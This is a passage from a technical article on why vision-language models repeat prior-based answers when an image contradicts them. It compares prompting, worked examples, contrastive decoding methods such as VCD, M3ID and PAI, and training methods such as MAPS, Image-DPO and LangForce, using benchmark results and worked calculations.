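Perception failure is the better explanation when the decisive detail is small or the picture is poor. This may apply to the birds' thin legs and the small car logos in VLMBias. But perception failure alone cannot explain why so many wrong answers match the usual number, which also requires a prior.

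Utilisation failure fits colour errors best, since models encode the colour about equally well whether they report it or not. It also fits cases where models name an object in a description, then deny it is there when asked directly. The evidence is mixed for leg counts. Models nearly always encode the shape of the extra leg, but probes found a clear representation of the true number in only 50% to 63% of errors.

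In some of the remaining cases, the model may represent the legs internally but never count them. This is a utilisation failure, but weakening the prior alone would not correct it, because the model would still have to count. That may be why, when Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds from their pictures, other errors replaced about half of the usual answers that disappeared.

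## Can reliance on the input be increased without retraining?

Users and developers can make a model rely more on its input without retraining, but the gains are usually small. Worked examples in the prompt help large models most, mainly when the image contradicts the prior. Contrastive decoding, which compares the model's probabilities with and without the input, can in principle correct a model that gives the evidence too little weight, but much of its reported success on yes-or-no tests comes from changing how often models answer "yes".

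### Instructions and step-by-step reasoning

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to look carefully. *Seeing is Believing* tested this with Qwen3-VL-8B on ViSiP-Bench, its collection of unusual but real scenes. When the prompt told the model to focus on the image, it repeated its prior answer on 40.6% of questions, down from 42.7%, and accuracy rose by 1.7 points. Similar instructions brought only small gains on CounterCount and VLMBias. An instruction can clarify that the question is about the image, but it seems to do little else.

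Asking the same model to reason step by step lowered its accuracy from 51.3% to 43.1%, and it repeated its prior answer on 47.7% of questions. The conclusion in *Seeing is Believing* that longer reasoning strengthens the prior is too general, because built-in reasoning slightly raised accuracy on CounterCount, and longer reasoning was associated with fewer usual answers on VLMBias. The models in those tests had learned to reason in training, whereas this version of Qwen3-VL was only prompted to do so. The content of the reasoning probably matters too, because each sentence becomes context for the answer. Describing the legs in the picture could help, while recalling how many legs peacocks have could hurt.

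### Worked examples in the prompt

Wang and colleagues, who proposed using worked examples to test whether a model can detect a peacock's third leg, also measured how much such examples help. They put up to 32 examples in the prompt, such as a five-legged dog with the answer "5". The tasks were counting legs, naming colours, identifying the shapes of traffic signs, and judging which way an object faces or where it is relative to another. Each possible answer appeared about equally often in the examples, so a model could not improve by copying the most common one.

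Sixteen examples raised the accuracy of the largest Qwen3-VL model (235 billion parameters) by 27.2 points on conflict items, which use altered pictures, and by 2.9 points on ordinary pictures. For the 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose by 15.1 points on conflict items and fell by 1.6 on ordinary pictures. This difference suggests that the examples taught more than the answer format, which should help equally with both kinds of picture. Smaller models gained less, and the 8-billion-parameter version got 11.5 points worse at judging the direction of objects in unusual poses.

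Wang and colleagues conclude that many of these errors occur in models that have the necessary visual skills but follow their priors. The large gains support this, but the model can also learn from the examples what the test is likely to contain. Half of the examples, where possible, were altered pictures. Seeing several animals with the wrong number of legs should raise the probability the model assigns to another. In Bayes' rule, the prior odds of an extra leg might rise from 1 in 999 to about even, so a dim photograph would be enough to justify answering "three". The examples may therefore weaken the prior without making the model use the picture any better. This would also explain why the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on counting rose by 32.6 points for altered animals but fell by 7.0 points for ordinary ones.

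In another experiment, researchers tested the prior without giving the model any examples. They identified image tokens whose internal vectors seemed to represent the animal's identity, such as "peacock", and hid them from the model while it answered. Counting accuracy rose by 14.2 points for Qwen3-VL-32B and 17.9 points for Gemma-4-31B, more than when they hid the same number of random tokens, so recognising the animal evidently contributes to the errors.

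Worked examples do not seem to teach models a skill they lack. They helped less with animals that had four or five legs, and they did not reliably help models count 8 to 16 plain shapes, a task where no prior suggests an answer.

### How contrastive decoding works

*Contrastive decoding* changes how a model chooses each token. The model runs once with the input and once with the input removed or damaged, and each possible token gets a score:

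score = (1 + a) × log p(with input) − a × log p(without input)

The number *a* sets the strength of the correction, and a = 0 gives ordinary decoding. The same formula can be written as:

score = log p(with input) + a × [log p(with input) − log p(without input)]

The part in brackets is positive for tokens that the input made more probable and negative for tokens that it made less probable.

Suppose a model gives "two" a probability of 55% when it has the picture of the three-legged peacock and 95% when it does not. For "three", the probabilities are 45% and 5%. With a = 1, undoing the logarithm turns each score into p(with)² ÷ p(without):

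| Token | With image | Without image | p(with)² ÷ p(without) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two | 55% | 95% | 0.32 | 7% |
| three | 45% | 5% | 4.05 | 93% |

Ordinary decoding favours "two", but contrastive decoding favours "three".

Bayes' rule helps to explain when this correction is justified. If the run without the image gives the model's prior odds, and the evidence is the change in log-odds that the image produces, then for any two tokens:

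new log-odds = prior log-odds + (1 + a) × evidence

Contrastive decoding therefore keeps the prior and gives the evidence more weight. In the example, the prior odds of "three" are 1 to 19, and the image multiplies them by about 15.5. Setting a = 1 applies that factor twice, which gives odds of about 12.7 to 1. This setting would correct the error exactly if the decoder had given the evidence only half its proper weight.

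If the encoder has lost the third leg, the two runs give similar probabilities, so the correction has little to amplify. If the model already weighs the evidence properly, the correction makes it overconfident. For the dim photograph in the first section, a = 1 would count the likelihood ratio of 100 twice and raise the probability of a third leg from 9% to 91%, even though the leg-like shape is more likely to be a twig or a shadow.

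### Why the method needs a cutoff

The subtraction can also give a nonsensical token a higher score than the correct one. Suppose the correct next token, perhaps the second half of a familiar phrase, has a probability of 97% with the image and 95% without it, while a nonsensical token has 2% with the image and 0.01% without it. With a = 1, the correct token scores 0.97² ÷ 0.95, or 0.99, and the nonsensical one scores 0.02² ÷ 0.0001, or 4. *PromptCD* (2026) warns of this problem with tokens that are extremely unlikely in the second run.

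The usual solution is a *plausibility cutoff*, which excludes any token whose probability with the input is below a set fraction of the top token's. With a fraction of 0.1, the threshold in this example is 9.7%, so the cutoff excludes the stray token. In the peacock example, the threshold is 5.5%, and "three" remains a candidate.

The cutoff also prevents contrastive decoding from correcting errors where the prior is most dominant. If the model gave "two" a probability of 95% even with the image, the threshold would be 9.5%, and "three", at 5%, would be excluded regardless of its score. *Self-Aug* (2025) adds that the cutoff may discard the correct token when the model is unsure, because the threshold depends only on the top probability.

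### What the second run leaves out

Speech researchers used a similar subtraction before it became common in VLMs. A 2021 method cited by Sayed and colleagues estimates a recogniser's internal language model, the text prior in its decoder, and subtracts it so that the score depends more on the recording. *Context-aware decoding* applies the same idea to text-only language models, subtracting the scores from a second run that omits the document from the prompt.

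*Visual contrastive decoding* (VCD) adds random noise to the picture for the second run, because a noisy picture can reveal the prior. In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show this with a picture of a black banana. As they added noise, the model gave "black" a lower probability and favoured "yellow" and "green". They normally use a = 1 and a cutoff of 0.1.

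M3ID, which Favero, Zancato and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding*, removes the picture entirely. Its correction gets stronger with each token:

a = e^(λt) − 1

Here t is the token's position and λ sets the rate of increase. With λ = 0.02, *a* is about 0.2 at the tenth token and 6.4 at the hundredth. The researchers chose this design because the image had less influence on LLaVA's predictions as its descriptions got longer. M3ID makes no correction when the model is already confident, which avoids disrupting words such as "of" that don't depend on the image. M3ID reduced the percentage of hallucinated objects in a LLaVA model's captions by 25%. But *First Logit Boosting* (2026) found that neither VCD nor M3ID stopped words for absent objects from becoming more likely in long descriptions.

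PAI, from Liu, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Paying More Attention to Image*, also removes the picture but keeps the instruction and the text so far. Its correction is much weaker, equivalent to a = 0.1, and PAI combines it with *attention amplification*. Before a model computes its attention weights, each image token has a raw score, s. PAI changes it as follows:

new s = s + α × |s|

For LLaVA, α is 0.5, so a score of 2 becomes 3. Because attention weights depend exponentially on these scores, the token's weight rises by a factor of about 2.7 relative to a token whose score stays the same.

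*PAINT* (2025) objects that PAI can amplify noise because it uses the same factor for every image token, relevant or not. The objection seems sound, because some image tokens attract heavy attention whatever the question. If their scores are already high, PAI would raise them most.

### How much the methods help on conflict items

*Seeing is Believing* compared these methods on Qwen3-VL-8B. The table covers only questions that the model did not answer correctly without the picture:

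| Method | Repeats its prior answer | Accuracy | Average visual information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7% | 51.3% | 10.6 |
| Prompt to focus on the image | 40.6% | 53.0% | 10.8 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 47.7% | 43.1% | 8.1 |
| Attention amplification alone | 42.1% | 52.1% | 10.9 |
| VCD | 39.2% | 55.5% | 12.1 |
| PAI | 39.0% | 55.2% | 12.4 |

VCD gave the largest gain in accuracy, about 180 more correct answers out of 4,353. Attention amplification did little on its own, so most of PAI's benefit probably came from the subtraction. The results cover only one fairly small model, and even with the best methods, it still repeated its prior answer on 39% of the questions.

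Visual information gain is a change in log-odds, so at a = 1, subtracting a second run with no image should roughly double it. VCD, which uses a noisy image instead, raised it by only 14%. One likely reason is that the noisy image still contained much of the evidence, so the subtraction removed some evidence along with the prior.

### Do the gains on yes-or-no tests come from better use of the image?

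Much of the early support for contrastive decoding came from POPE, which asks whether an object is in the picture. In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin, Si and Wang (2025) argue that its gains there have little to do with reducing hallucination. They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B with *greedy decoding*, which always chooses the token with the highest score. Half of the correct answers on POPE are "yes", but the model said "yes" too rarely on one set of questions and too often on another:

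| Questions | Decoding | Accuracy | "Yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO, random absent objects | Greedy | 87.1% | 39.2% |
| | VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% |
| GQA, objects that often appear together | Greedy | 80.9% | 54.0% |
| | VCD | 78.0% | 63.3% |

VCD increased the share of "yes" answers on both sets, which improved results on the first but worsened them on the second. The model mostly answered "no" when given a noisy picture, so subtracting that run's output favoured "yes" whether or not the object was there.

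Simple tricks had the same effect. On the first set, changing the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" were close raised accuracy to 89.6%, more than VCD did. Adding "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt raised it to 87.6%.

The second part of the criticism is that the cutoff can improve accuracy without any contrast between two runs. Leng and colleagues compared VCD with *sampling*, which chooses tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. In one example, LLaVA gave the correct answer, "no", a probability of 91.2%, so sampling would produce the wrong answer 8.8% of the time. The cutoff excludes "yes" because 8.8% is less than a tenth of 91.2%, and the model then always answers correctly.

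Yin and colleagues say the cutoff accounts for nearly all the gains. In their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on GQA, this is true for two of POPE's three versions. In the third, which uses randomly chosen absent objects, the cutoff alone added 1.6 points, while VCD added 2.8 but also increased the share of "yes" answers.

In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how VCD's correction changed the log-odds of "yes" on POPE questions that LLaVA-1.5-7B had answered "yes". VCD raised them by 3.3 on average when the object was absent, and the answer therefore wrong, and by 3.6 when it was present. It made "yes" more likely for 96.5% of the wrong answers.

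Adding the same constant to every question raised accuracy from 85.5% with greedy decoding to 86.9%, better than all three contrastive methods tested. The constant was chosen using the test questions, which inflates its accuracy, but it contains no information about any picture. The model's internal states still distinguished present objects from absent ones fairly well when the picture was noisy, which fits the explanation that VCD subtracts useful evidence.

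VCD has had mixed results on image descriptions. In tests by Bendre and colleagues, LLaVA named an absent object in 57.2% of its descriptions with VCD, 57.4% with plain sampling, 53.4% with sampling and the cutoff, and 50.0% with greedy decoding. Greedy decoding was also best for the two newer models they tested. Xiao and colleagues, however, report a lower rate with VCD than with greedy decoding for LLaVA-1.5 (45.5% versus 48.3%) and for two of three other models.

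### Does the criticism apply to every version?

Tests with more than two options avoid a shift toward "yes". In *CONCOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models which of five objects was in a picture. LLaVA-1.5-7B was right 71.1% of the time without a correction and 69.2% with VCD. But accuracy rose to 77.5% with ICD, which uses a misleading instruction in the second run, and to 81.5% with SID and 83.1% with AvisC, which both alter the image tokens inside the model.

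VCD's correction favoured the object in the picture over the absent ones for only 41.6% of questions, compared with 98.3% for AvisC's. Increasing *a* from 1 to 3 therefore lowered VCD's accuracy to 63.3% and raised AvisC's to 87.2%. On POPE, AvisC increased correct "yes" answers and reduced false ones, so its gain there was not just a shift toward "yes".

These results suggest that the choice of second run matters more than the formula. They may overstate the benefit, because Chen and colleagues measured accuracy with sampling. If the second run gives all five options similar scores, the formula only makes the most likely option more likely to be chosen, as greedy decoding would. The results also vary between models, and ICD lowered accuracy on both versions of InstructBLIP.

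The criticism of the POPE results does not apply to VCD's gain on ViSiP-Bench, because every question there has four options and a preference for "yes" cannot help. VCD may therefore have a small real effect on conflict items, even though its POPE scores are poor evidence of one.

### Can cropping and zooming help?

Another approach is to give the model a better view of the picture. Wang and colleagues cite two methods that do this. V* guides the model's search through a picture, and ZoomEye zooms in on smaller and smaller regions. Some recent models, starting with OpenAI's o3 in 2025, can also crop and enlarge pictures while they reason.

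Zooming should help most with perception failures. In Shi's tests on pictures of text, a model could copy the words it needed far more often when the letters were larger. But enlarging a picture can reveal a detail only if the original file contains it.

Cropping might also hide whatever triggers the prior. The evidence on conflict items comes mainly from tests in which researchers, not models, changed the view. Removing backgrounds and cropping the animals helped considerably on VLMBias, but blurring everything except the parts to be counted helped much less on CounterCount. A model that chooses for itself when to zoom may not zoom in on a peacock's legs if it is already confident that there are two.

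### What the extra accuracy costs

Contrastive decoding runs the model twice for every token, as *First Logit Boosting* points out, so it roughly doubles the computation needed to write an answer. The second run takes less computation if it doesn't include the picture. In LLaVA, a picture takes up 576 tokens, which VCD processes again with noise added to the picture, while M3ID and PAI leave them out.

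Worked examples need only one run of the model, but they make the prompt much longer. At 576 tokens per picture, 32 examples would add more than 18,000 tokens. A developer who asks many similar questions can store and reuse the processed examples, which saves much of the computation but still takes up memory. Someone also has to find or make suitable examples for each task.

Many users of commercial models can change only the prompt and the picture, or use whatever image tools the developer provides. They cannot use contrastive decoding, because it requires the model's token probabilities. They also cannot use attention amplification or the learned steering vector described in the previous section, because both require access to the model's internal computations.

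## Can training make a model rely more on its input?

Training can make a model rely more on its input. When the input conflicts with the model's prior, training has helped somewhat more than changes to the prompt or the decoding. On ViSiP-Bench, a training method called MAPS reduced the share of questions on which Qwen3-VL-8B repeated its prior answer from 42.7% to 35.1%, while the best decoding methods reduced it to about 39%. Some other training methods make the model worse at ordinary tasks. A higher score after training also does not always mean that the model learned to use its input.

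### What should a remedy achieve?

A model can improve on conflict items without using its input any better. If training taught it that test pictures usually show something odd, it could answer "three" whenever it was asked to count a peacock's legs, even if the picture showed two.

A good remedy should therefore improve a model's accuracy on conflict items, such as the three-legged peacock, without reducing it on ordinary ones, such as a two-legged peacock. It should not improve accuracy on conflict items when the picture is missing. Only the picture shows the third leg, so a correct answer without the picture could only be a guess.

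### Fine-tuning on conflict items

The most direct approach is to train a model on examples in which the answer favored by its learned priors is wrong. VQA v2 provided a mild version of this by pairing each question with two pictures that had different answers.

Wang and colleagues tried it on Qwen2-Audio-Instruct, which had almost completely trusted false descriptions of recordings. They fine-tuned the model on 1,000 examples with mismatched descriptions, drawn from questions about everyday sounds and about emotion in speech. They kept a third task, recognising non-verbal sounds that people make, for testing only. The table shows accuracy before and after training:

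| Task | False description | True description | Irrelevant description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday sounds | 1.5% → 42.1% | 100% → 90.9% | 75.5% → 89.2% |
| Emotion in speech | 0.0% → 43.8% | 100% → 60.6% | 27.8% → 47.2% |
| Non-verbal sounds (not in training) | 11.8% → 17.7% | 99.8% → 96.2% | 85.7% → 92.1% |

The model got much better at resisting false descriptions on the tasks it had trained on, but only slightly better on the new one. It seems to have learned little about checking descriptions in general.

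The trained model also made less use of true descriptions, so training improves overall accuracy only if enough descriptions are false. If every description is either true or false, the threshold is about 18% false for everyday sounds and about 47% for emotion in speech.

These conflicts are with text in the prompt, but fine-tuning can also help when a picture contradicts general knowledge, as it did on WhatIfVis.

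### Teaching a model true exceptions

*Seeing is Believing* introduces MAPS (Model-Aware Prior Softening), which targets a particular model's strongest expectations. Claude Opus 4.7 turns each common expectation, such as that swans are white, into a question with ten possible answers. The researchers put these questions to the model and keep the expectations for which it gives one answer a probability above 90%. For each of these, Claude writes 20 sentences about rare but real exceptions, such as black swans, and the researchers fine-tune the model on the sentences.

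MAPS should work mainly by weakening the prior, since its sentences come without pictures and so don't directly teach a model to see better. Suppose it raises the prior odds of an exception from 1:999 to 1:99. A picture that favors the exception with a likelihood ratio of 200 would then make the exception more likely than not, which it would not have done at the original odds.

The researchers compared MAPS on Qwen3-VL-8B with two other methods. NaPO (noise-aware preference optimisation) trains a model to prefer answers that fit the picture over answers that fit the prior. "Post-hoc" penalises answers that the model would also give to an empty image. The first three columns of results are from ViSiP-Bench, and the last three are accuracies on general benchmarks:

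| Method | Repeats its prior answer | Accuracy | Correct without the picture | MMMU-Pro | MMStar | RealWorldQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7% | 51.3% | 147 | 55.9% | 70.9% | 71.5% |
| NaPO | 37.1% | 57.3% | 209 | 49.5% | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| MAPS | 35.1% | 59.0% | 154 | 56.8% | 69.3% | 71.7% |
| Post-hoc | 32.1% | 61.9% | 385 | 41.9% | 56.2% | 53.1% |

Post-hoc has the lowest adherence to the prior, but the number of questions the model answered correctly without pictures rose from 147 to 385 out of 4,500. The questions do not hint at the unusual answer, so the model may partly have learned to guess it. Favouring unusual answers would also raise accuracy with the pictures, even if the model used them no better.

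Another explanation in *Seeing is Believing* is that the penalty damaged the model's knowledge and pushed its answers without pictures toward random guessing. Random guessing would get about 1,125 questions right, so 385 could result if roughly a quarter of the answers were random. But then fewer of the model's errors with the picture should match its answers without it. Of those errors, 84% matched, close to the 86% under MAPS and the 88% before training. This fits learned guessing slightly better.

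It is also unclear whether Post-hoc is a training method. *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Penalization of Language Priors* (Zhang et al., 2024) describes it as a correction to a model's predictions, but the comparison lists it as training.

MAPS does much better on the other criteria. It added only seven correct answers without pictures, and no general benchmark score changed by more than 2 points. In tests on six other models, adherence fell by 3.4 to 8.1 points, and general scores changed by less than a point. But general benchmarks do not include the ordinary counterparts of the conflict items. A model trained on 20 sentences about oddly shaped watermelons might start to misdescribe round ones, and its general scores would barely change.

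MAPS may also have benefited from overlap between its training data and the test. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the training sentences and suggested the exceptions behind ViSiP-Bench. The researchers kept the prompts separate, but a common expectation has a limited number of real exceptions, so some may appear in both. The model's score without pictures barely changed, though, which at least suggests that it did not simply memorise unusual answers.

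The 90% threshold was a compromise. When the researchers lowered it to 50% with the same amount of training text, adherence fell further, to 33.1%. But the number of correct answers without pictures rose to 218, and accuracy on MMMU-Pro fell to 50.9%. Weakening the model's weaker priors as well apparently did more harm than good.

Average visual information gain, the change in log-odds that the picture produces, rose from 10.6 to 18.8 under MAPS. In a model that follows Bayes' rule, weakening the prior alone would not change this figure. The model may now rely more on the picture, or training may just have made the model's probabilities more extreme.

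### Comparing the same answer with clear and damaged pictures

In ordinary preference training, a model can often identify the better of two answers from the text alone. Luo and colleagues designed Image-DPO to prevent this. It keeps the question and answer the same but changes the picture, and trains the model to assign the answer a higher probability with the clear picture than with a damaged one.

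The method first measures how much training has changed the answer's probability with each picture:

clear gain = ln(new probability with the clear picture ÷ old probability with it)

damaged gain = ln(new probability with the damaged picture ÷ old probability with it)

The old probabilities come from a copy of the model from before the training. The loss is then:

loss = −ln σ(α × (clear gain − damaged gain))

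The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and α sets how strongly the difference counts. (The paper's main formula omits the logarithms in the gains, but its derivation includes them.)

Suppose the answer is "three" and α is 1. Before training, both gains are 0, so σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Training raises the probability of "three" from 40% to 60% with the clear picture and lowers it from 20% to 10% with a blurred one. The gains are now 0.41 and −0.69, their difference is 1.10, and the loss falls to 0.29. If the model instead learned to say "three" more often regardless of the picture, and both probabilities rose by half, the difference would still be 0 and the loss would stay at 0.69.

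Because the loss depends only on the difference, it can fall even when the model becomes less likely to give the correct answer. It would also fall to 0.29 if the probability of "three" dropped from 40% to 30% with the clear picture and from 20% to 5% with the blurred one.

To make the training data, the VLM proposed changes to existing pictures, image generators carried them out, and the VLM wrote questions and answers about the results. The researchers then damaged the pictures by blurring them, pixelating them or altering an object.

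Image-DPO raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on ViLP's conflict items from 29.7% to 34.2% when a misleading fact preceded each question. On items where the usual answer was correct, accuracy rose from 71.3% to 75.0%, so the model did not improve just by avoiding usual answers. The share of its image descriptions that mentioned an object that wasn't in the image fell from 49.1% to 45.0%.

Luo and colleagues also trained the model with ordinary DPO on data from the same generation process. It scored 31.3% on the conflict items, and 31.0% when they damaged the pictures in that training too. Comparing pictures instead of answers therefore seems to add about three points.

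The gains may be modest partly because of the questions. Many of the published samples call for speculation, such as what a futuristic train suggests about a city's progress. The answers depend little on details in the picture, so comparing pictures teaches the model little about checking those details.

Another model, Cambrian-8B, had a larger gain in accuracy, from 8.7% to 20.8%, but some of the increase may come from following instructions better. Before training, it had often failed to answer in one word as instructed.

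### Separating the scene from the instruction

For robot policies, the neglected input is often the instruction. Lian and colleagues address this with LangForce, which changes the training objective. It starts from Bayes' rule:

P(action | scene, instruction) = P(action | scene) × P(instruction | action, scene) ÷ P(instruction | scene)

P(action | scene) is the prior, or what the robot usually does in such a scene. The rest of the formula measures how much the robot's action reveals about its instruction beyond what the scene already reveals. LangForce tries to increase the logarithm of that part:

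ln P(instruction | action, scene) − ln P(instruction | scene)

Suppose a scene contains a bowl, a stove and a drawer, and two instructions are equally likely. If the robot puts the bowl in the drawer only when told to, seeing its movement raises the probability of the correct instruction from 0.5 to 1, so the difference in log probability is ln 1 − ln 0.5, or 0.69. If it makes the same movement for both instructions, the probability stays at 0.5 and the difference is 0.

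The difference is also 0 when a scene allows only one instruction, so the objective cannot teach a model to use the instruction from such scenes alone. Lian and colleagues therefore see collecting more ambiguous scenes as the long-term solution, and present LangForce as a way to make better use of existing data.

To train both a scene-only policy and a full one, the researchers add 64 trainable tokens to the VLM. Only the vectors of these tokens reach the network that produces movements, and each token can attend only to tokens before it. In one branch of the training, the added tokens come after the image but before the instruction, so they can support only a scene-based policy. In the other, they come after both. The total loss is:

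loss = 0.7 × action loss with the instruction + 0.3 × action loss without it − 0.1 × instruction term

The instruction term rewards the added tokens in the scene-only branch for helping the VLM predict the instruction. This does not quite match the theory, because those tokens have received only the image and cannot contain information about the instruction that isn't in the image. The term may still help by making the tokens represent the tasks that a scene allows.

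LangForce raised success from 55.2% to 66.5% on SimplerEnv and from 47.8% to 52.6% on RoboCasa. With the added tokens alone, success on SimplerEnv was 57.5%, so most of the gain there came from the new objective and the two branches. The robot uses only the full branch when it acts, so the method does not slow it down.

A real robot trained to pick up four kinds of vegetable succeeded in 97 of 120 attempts, compared with 71 for the standard policy. With a block in a colour it had not seen in training, it succeeded in 9 of 30 attempts, compared with 2 for the standard policy. Success in these tests requires a good grasp as well as the right object, so the results do not show how many of the avoided failures came from ignoring the instruction.

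### Rewarding answers that need the picture

In reinforcement learning, a model generates several answers to a question, and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. The reward usually depends only on whether an answer is correct and in the requested format.

Singla and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B in this way on their benchmark, which has several versions of each question about the same picture. Accuracy rose by 17 to 27 points on new pictures. On questions from sources not used in training, it rose from 40.9% to between 48.6% and 58.4%, depending on the version used for training. They conclude that training can reduce reliance on textual priors. They accept that better formatting may explain part of the first gain, but treat the second as free of this problem. However, better formatting can also improve accuracy on new sources, and neither result shows that the model learned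 to use pictures more.

A model can improve on visual problems even when the images are withheld during training. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on geometry problems, once with the diagrams and once with plain grey images in their place. Tested with diagrams, the first model had gained 23.8 percentage points and the second 12.5, about half as much. For a 7-billion-parameter model, training on grey images produced 78% of the gain from training with diagrams. Better formatting was not the main reason for the grey-image gains, because the smaller model still achieved about half the gain on questions where it had already given a readable answer before training.

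Neither of the smaller models gained more than 4 points when tested without diagrams. Testing a trained model without its input can therefore reveal learned guessing, but not this problem. A stricter check is to repeat the training without the input and measure how much of the gain remains.

Longer training can make a model worse at using pictures. After 400 steps of training with real diagrams, the small model's accuracy on geometry had risen from 17.5% to about 44%, but its score for finding a named point in a plot and reading its coordinates had fallen from 45.5% to about 41%.

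Ye and colleagues then designed training questions that a model could not answer without the picture. One question asks for the x-coordinate of the lowest point in a plot. That point is at (−1, −1) in one version of the plot and at (6, −1) in another, so the correct answer to the same question changes from −1 to 6. Without the plots, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model answered only 0.3% of the training questions correctly. Half of the reward was still for a correct answer and half for the right format.

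Training on plots with 8 or 12 points raised accuracy on plots with 20 points from 42.5% to 87.5%. When grey images replaced the plots at test time, accuracy fell to zero. Training on grey images brought almost no gain. Adding captions that answered the training questions shrank the gain by nearly two thirds, even though the plots were still there.

This is strong evidence that a model learns to use a picture when it has no other way to earn the reward. However, these questions are not conflict items, because a model has no reason to expect a particular coordinate. The result therefore does not show that the same training would make a model count the third leg in a picture of a three-legged peacock.

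Other methods encourage image use more directly. *MMRPT* (2025) hides one word of a caption and trains the model to supply it, using only words that a text-only language model has labeled impossible to infer from the rest. *Faithful-MR1* (2026) masks the visual evidence to find which words in an answer change in probability. It then gives correct answers an extra reward if the model attends to the image more at those words than elsewhere. Attention is an unreliable sign that a model is using the image, so a model might learn to earn this reward without relying on the image more.

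*Harnessing Image Question Dependence for Better VLM Test-time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards answers that depend on both the picture and the question. The method computes the probability of each word in an answer with the full input, with the picture masked, and with the question masked. An answer scores well only if it depends on both throughout, not just at a few words. The lower of the picture and question scores limits the reward, and low confidence can limit it further.

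An answer can depend heavily on the picture and still be wrong, as when a model misreads a number. Rewarding dependence on the picture can also penalise correct answers to ordinary questions. For example, a picture of a normal peacock barely changes the probability of the answer "two", because the prior already makes that answer likely.

Conflict items pose another difficulty for reinforcement learning, which needs some correct answers to reward. Ye and colleagues, like Singla and colleagues, used a method called GRPO, which compares a group of answers to the same question. With five answers, each correct with probability p, the chance that a group contains both right and wrong ones is:

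1 − p⁵ − (1 − p)⁵

When reinforcement learning compares five sampled answers to the same question, the model can learn from correctness only if the group contains both right and wrong answers. If each answer has a 50% chance of being right, 94% of groups contain both. If the chance is 2%, roughly the average accuracy on the altered animals in VLMBias, only about 10% do. This kind of training therefore gets the weakest signal where the prior is strongest. Fine-tuning on correct answers first might raise the chance of a right answer enough for the rewards to work.
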